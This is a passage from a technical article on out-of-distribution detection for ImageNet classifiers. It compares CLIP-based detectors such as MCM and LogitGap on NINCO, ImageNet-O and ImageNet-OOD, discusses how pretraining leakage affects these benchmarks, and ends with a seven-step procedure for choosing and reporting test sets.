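Pretraining on captions also helped less than pretraining on ImageNet-21K's labels. Two ViT-B networks pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K reached 49.1% and 53.7%, compared with 27.5% for the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although both were slightly more accurate than that model. Their counterparts, which were also trained on about 12,000 ImageNet classes between CLIP pretraining and fine-tuning, reached about 40%. The improvement could come from better features or from overlap with NINCO's classes, and the published results don't separate these explanations.

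### CLIP as a detector

CLIP can also detect unfamiliar objects without training on ImageNet-1K. It has one network for images and one for text, trained on web images and their captions so that matching pairs get similar vectors. In zero-shot classification, a researcher writes a short description for each class, such as "a photo of a jellyfish", and computes the similarity between the image's vector and each description's vector. These similarities serve as logits, and CLIP predicts the class with the highest one.

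Maximum concept matching (MCM), the standard detector for CLIP, divides these similarities by a temperature τ and then computes MSP from them. The temperature controls how much a small lead in similarity raises the top class's softmax probability.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed an alternative called LogitGap. It subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest one, and uses only the top N logits because the rest add noise:

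LogitGap = z₁ − (z₂ + … + z_N) / (N − 1), with the logits in descending order

For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the score is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Subtracting 5 from each logit gives 0, −3 and −4 and the same score, so LogitGap, like softmax, doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. Liang and colleagues choose N without real OOD images. They use at most 100 ID images and artificial outliers, which they make by blending the images' features and adding noise.

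The LogitGap paper also proves that the method's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's, but the proof holds only when the softmax temperature τ is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, τ must exceed 1,998. The softmax is then almost flat, and MCM ranks images in nearly the same order as LogitGap computed over all the logits. The evidence for LogitGap at ordinary temperatures is therefore experimental. The table gives AUROC for a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 model, with all of ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data.

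| Detector | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.0% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| MaxLogit | 74.4% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| MCM | 73.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| LogitGap | 76.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

ImageNet-O isn't especially hard for CLIP. With MCM, CLIP detects its photographs slightly more easily than those in ImageNet-OOD, which is unfiltered, whereas BiT with MSP scored much lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O. CLIP's mistakes evidently overlap much less than BiT's with those of the ResNet-50 used to select the photographs, so for CLIP the set is closer to an ordinary test than an adversarial one.

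CLIP is still a fairly weak detector on these sets. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 67.1% for a larger zero-shot CLIP model, worse than the 62.1% of a ResNet-50 with its best detector. Zhang and colleagues compared three networks of about the same size. On easy OOD sets, zero-shot CLIP clearly beat a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, but it had no consistent advantage on hard ones. They think it is too early to draw a conclusion because most detectors do not work with zero-shot CLIP. The third network, DINOv2, learned from images without labels or captions, and it beat the ImageNet-1K classifier in every comparison after they trained a simple classifier on its features.

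Fine-tuning CLIP on a few in-distribution images doesn't reliably improve out-of-distribution detection. Liang and colleagues tested ID-Like, a method that also learns descriptions of likely outliers. With one training image per class and LogitGap as the score, ID-Like raised AUROC on NINCO from 76.5% to 80.9% but lowered it on ImageNet-O from 81.5% to 78.2%.

### What counts as unseen for a web-trained model

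A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has no "*Tyrannosaurus rex*" label, but CLIP was very likely trained on many pictures of the animal with its name in the caption. OpenAI has not published the training set of its CLIP models, so other researchers cannot check which objects or test photographs it includes.

For such a model, an OOD image is one whose object is not on the user's list of names. This definition suits many applications. An app that identifies garden birds, for example, should reject a photograph of a squirrel even if the underlying model can recognize squirrels. A good score shows that the model can tell listed objects from unlisted ones, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles objects that nobody had photographed and captioned when the training data were collected, such as a new product or a newly discovered species.

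A detector that receives extra names can have one of the two abilities without the other. Some of the CLIP methods that Liang and colleagues review compare each image with the known classes and also with words from an outside vocabulary or categories that a language model suggests. If the known classes are birds, for example, the detector rejects an image that matches "squirrel" better than any bird. ImageNet-O takes its labels from WordNet, so a vocabulary drawn from WordNet would contain the name of every "unknown" class in the test. Using such a vocabulary may be sensible in a product, but it turns the test back into ordinary classification.

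The length of the ID list also strongly affects AUROC. When Liang and colleagues reduced the list from 1,000 ImageNet classes to 100, LogitGap's AUROC on ImageNet-O rose from 81.5% to 92.0% with the same model and the same OOD photographs. On a test they describe as semantically hard, with ten ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar ones as OOD, LogitGap with CLIP reached 99.1%, close to a perfect score. A shorter list gives an unfamiliar object fewer names to match by accident.

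### ImageNet-O in current practice

In an appendix to the OpenOOD v1.5 paper, Zhang and colleagues criticize another software library, PyTorch-OOD, for including ImageNet-O despite the bias from filtering its images with a ResNet-50. This is the closest they come to giving a reason for leaving the set out of OpenOOD v1.5.

That objection is sound for a benchmark that ranks detectors mainly on a ResNet-50. But SSB-hard, which they use alongside NINCO, has the same pretraining leak as ImageNet-O, because its 49,000 photographs come from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found known objects in 41.6% of the photographs they sampled from SSB-hard, about twice the rate for ImageNet-O.

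Zhang and colleagues require any OOD images used in training to come from different classes than the test images, because an earlier version of OpenOOD broke this rule and "silently" turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. They make an exception for CLIP and DINOv2. The exception is understandable, since applying the rule to pretraining would exclude most large models, but it means the benchmark compares models with very different exposure to the test classes.

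ImageNet-O is still used alongside newer sets. Liang and colleagues report results on it, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also includes it. For vision-language models such as CLIP, a natural replacement is the 2025 benchmark that splits one dataset's classes into ID and OOD groups, although the model may have seen the OOD classes during pretraining.

ImageNet-O has no single best score to quote because the protocols differ so much. With all of ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data, the pretrained transformer scored 92.8% in 2022 and zero-shot CLIP scored 81.5% in 2025, but the transformer had trained on the test photographs with their labels. CLIP's 92.0% comes from the easier 100-class test, so it can't be compared directly with the transformer's score.

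AUPR is even less comparable across papers. Liang and colleagues report 99.0% on ImageNet-O, compared with 24.8% for the best network in the original paper. Liang and colleagues almost certainly treat ID images as positive, which would make chance-level AUPR 96.2% with 50,000 ID and 2,000 OOD images.

### Choosing and reporting a test set

These problems suggest the following procedure for anyone who tests an ImageNet-1K classifier today:

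1. Decide what the test should establish. If the system only has to reject objects outside its list of classes, the OOD set may include objects from pretraining. If it has to notice objects it has never seen, only classes absent from pretraining count, and the researcher needs access to the pretraining data to find them.
2. Declare the pretraining data. Name every dataset, say whether it had labels or captions, and list which test photographs and test classes it contains. Where possible, report the same design trained only on ImageNet-1K beside the pretrained version.
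3. Prefer hard sets that no single classifier filtered. NINCO suits networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K best, because that dataset supplied only one of its classes. ImageNet-OOD is useful for networks without such pretraining. A builder who wants to filter should use several networks with different designs and training data, publish the cutoffs, and keep those networks out of the ranking.
4. Use cleaned images. Bitterwolf and colleagues released 2,715 photographs that remained after they checked samples of 400 from eleven older test sets. They recommend reporting results on these whenever a paper uses the original sets.
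5. Fix the protocol before running any detector. OpenOOD v1.5 is a good model, with 45,000 ImageNet validation images for testing and the other 5,000 for tuning, along with 1,763 OpenImage-O photographs. State the number of ID classes, and give AUPR only with its positive class and chance level.
6. Publish results for each OOD class, as well as their average and spread. NINCO has about 92 photographs per class, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Small differences on one class mean little, but a class that a detector accepts 98% of the time is a clear warning.
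7. Add a few artificial images that any detector should reject. With a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, both ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every plain black, white and gray image that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, although MSP rejected them all. A covered or broken camera can produce such images. The team suggests counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and reporting the number of failures separately so that a good average cannot hide them.
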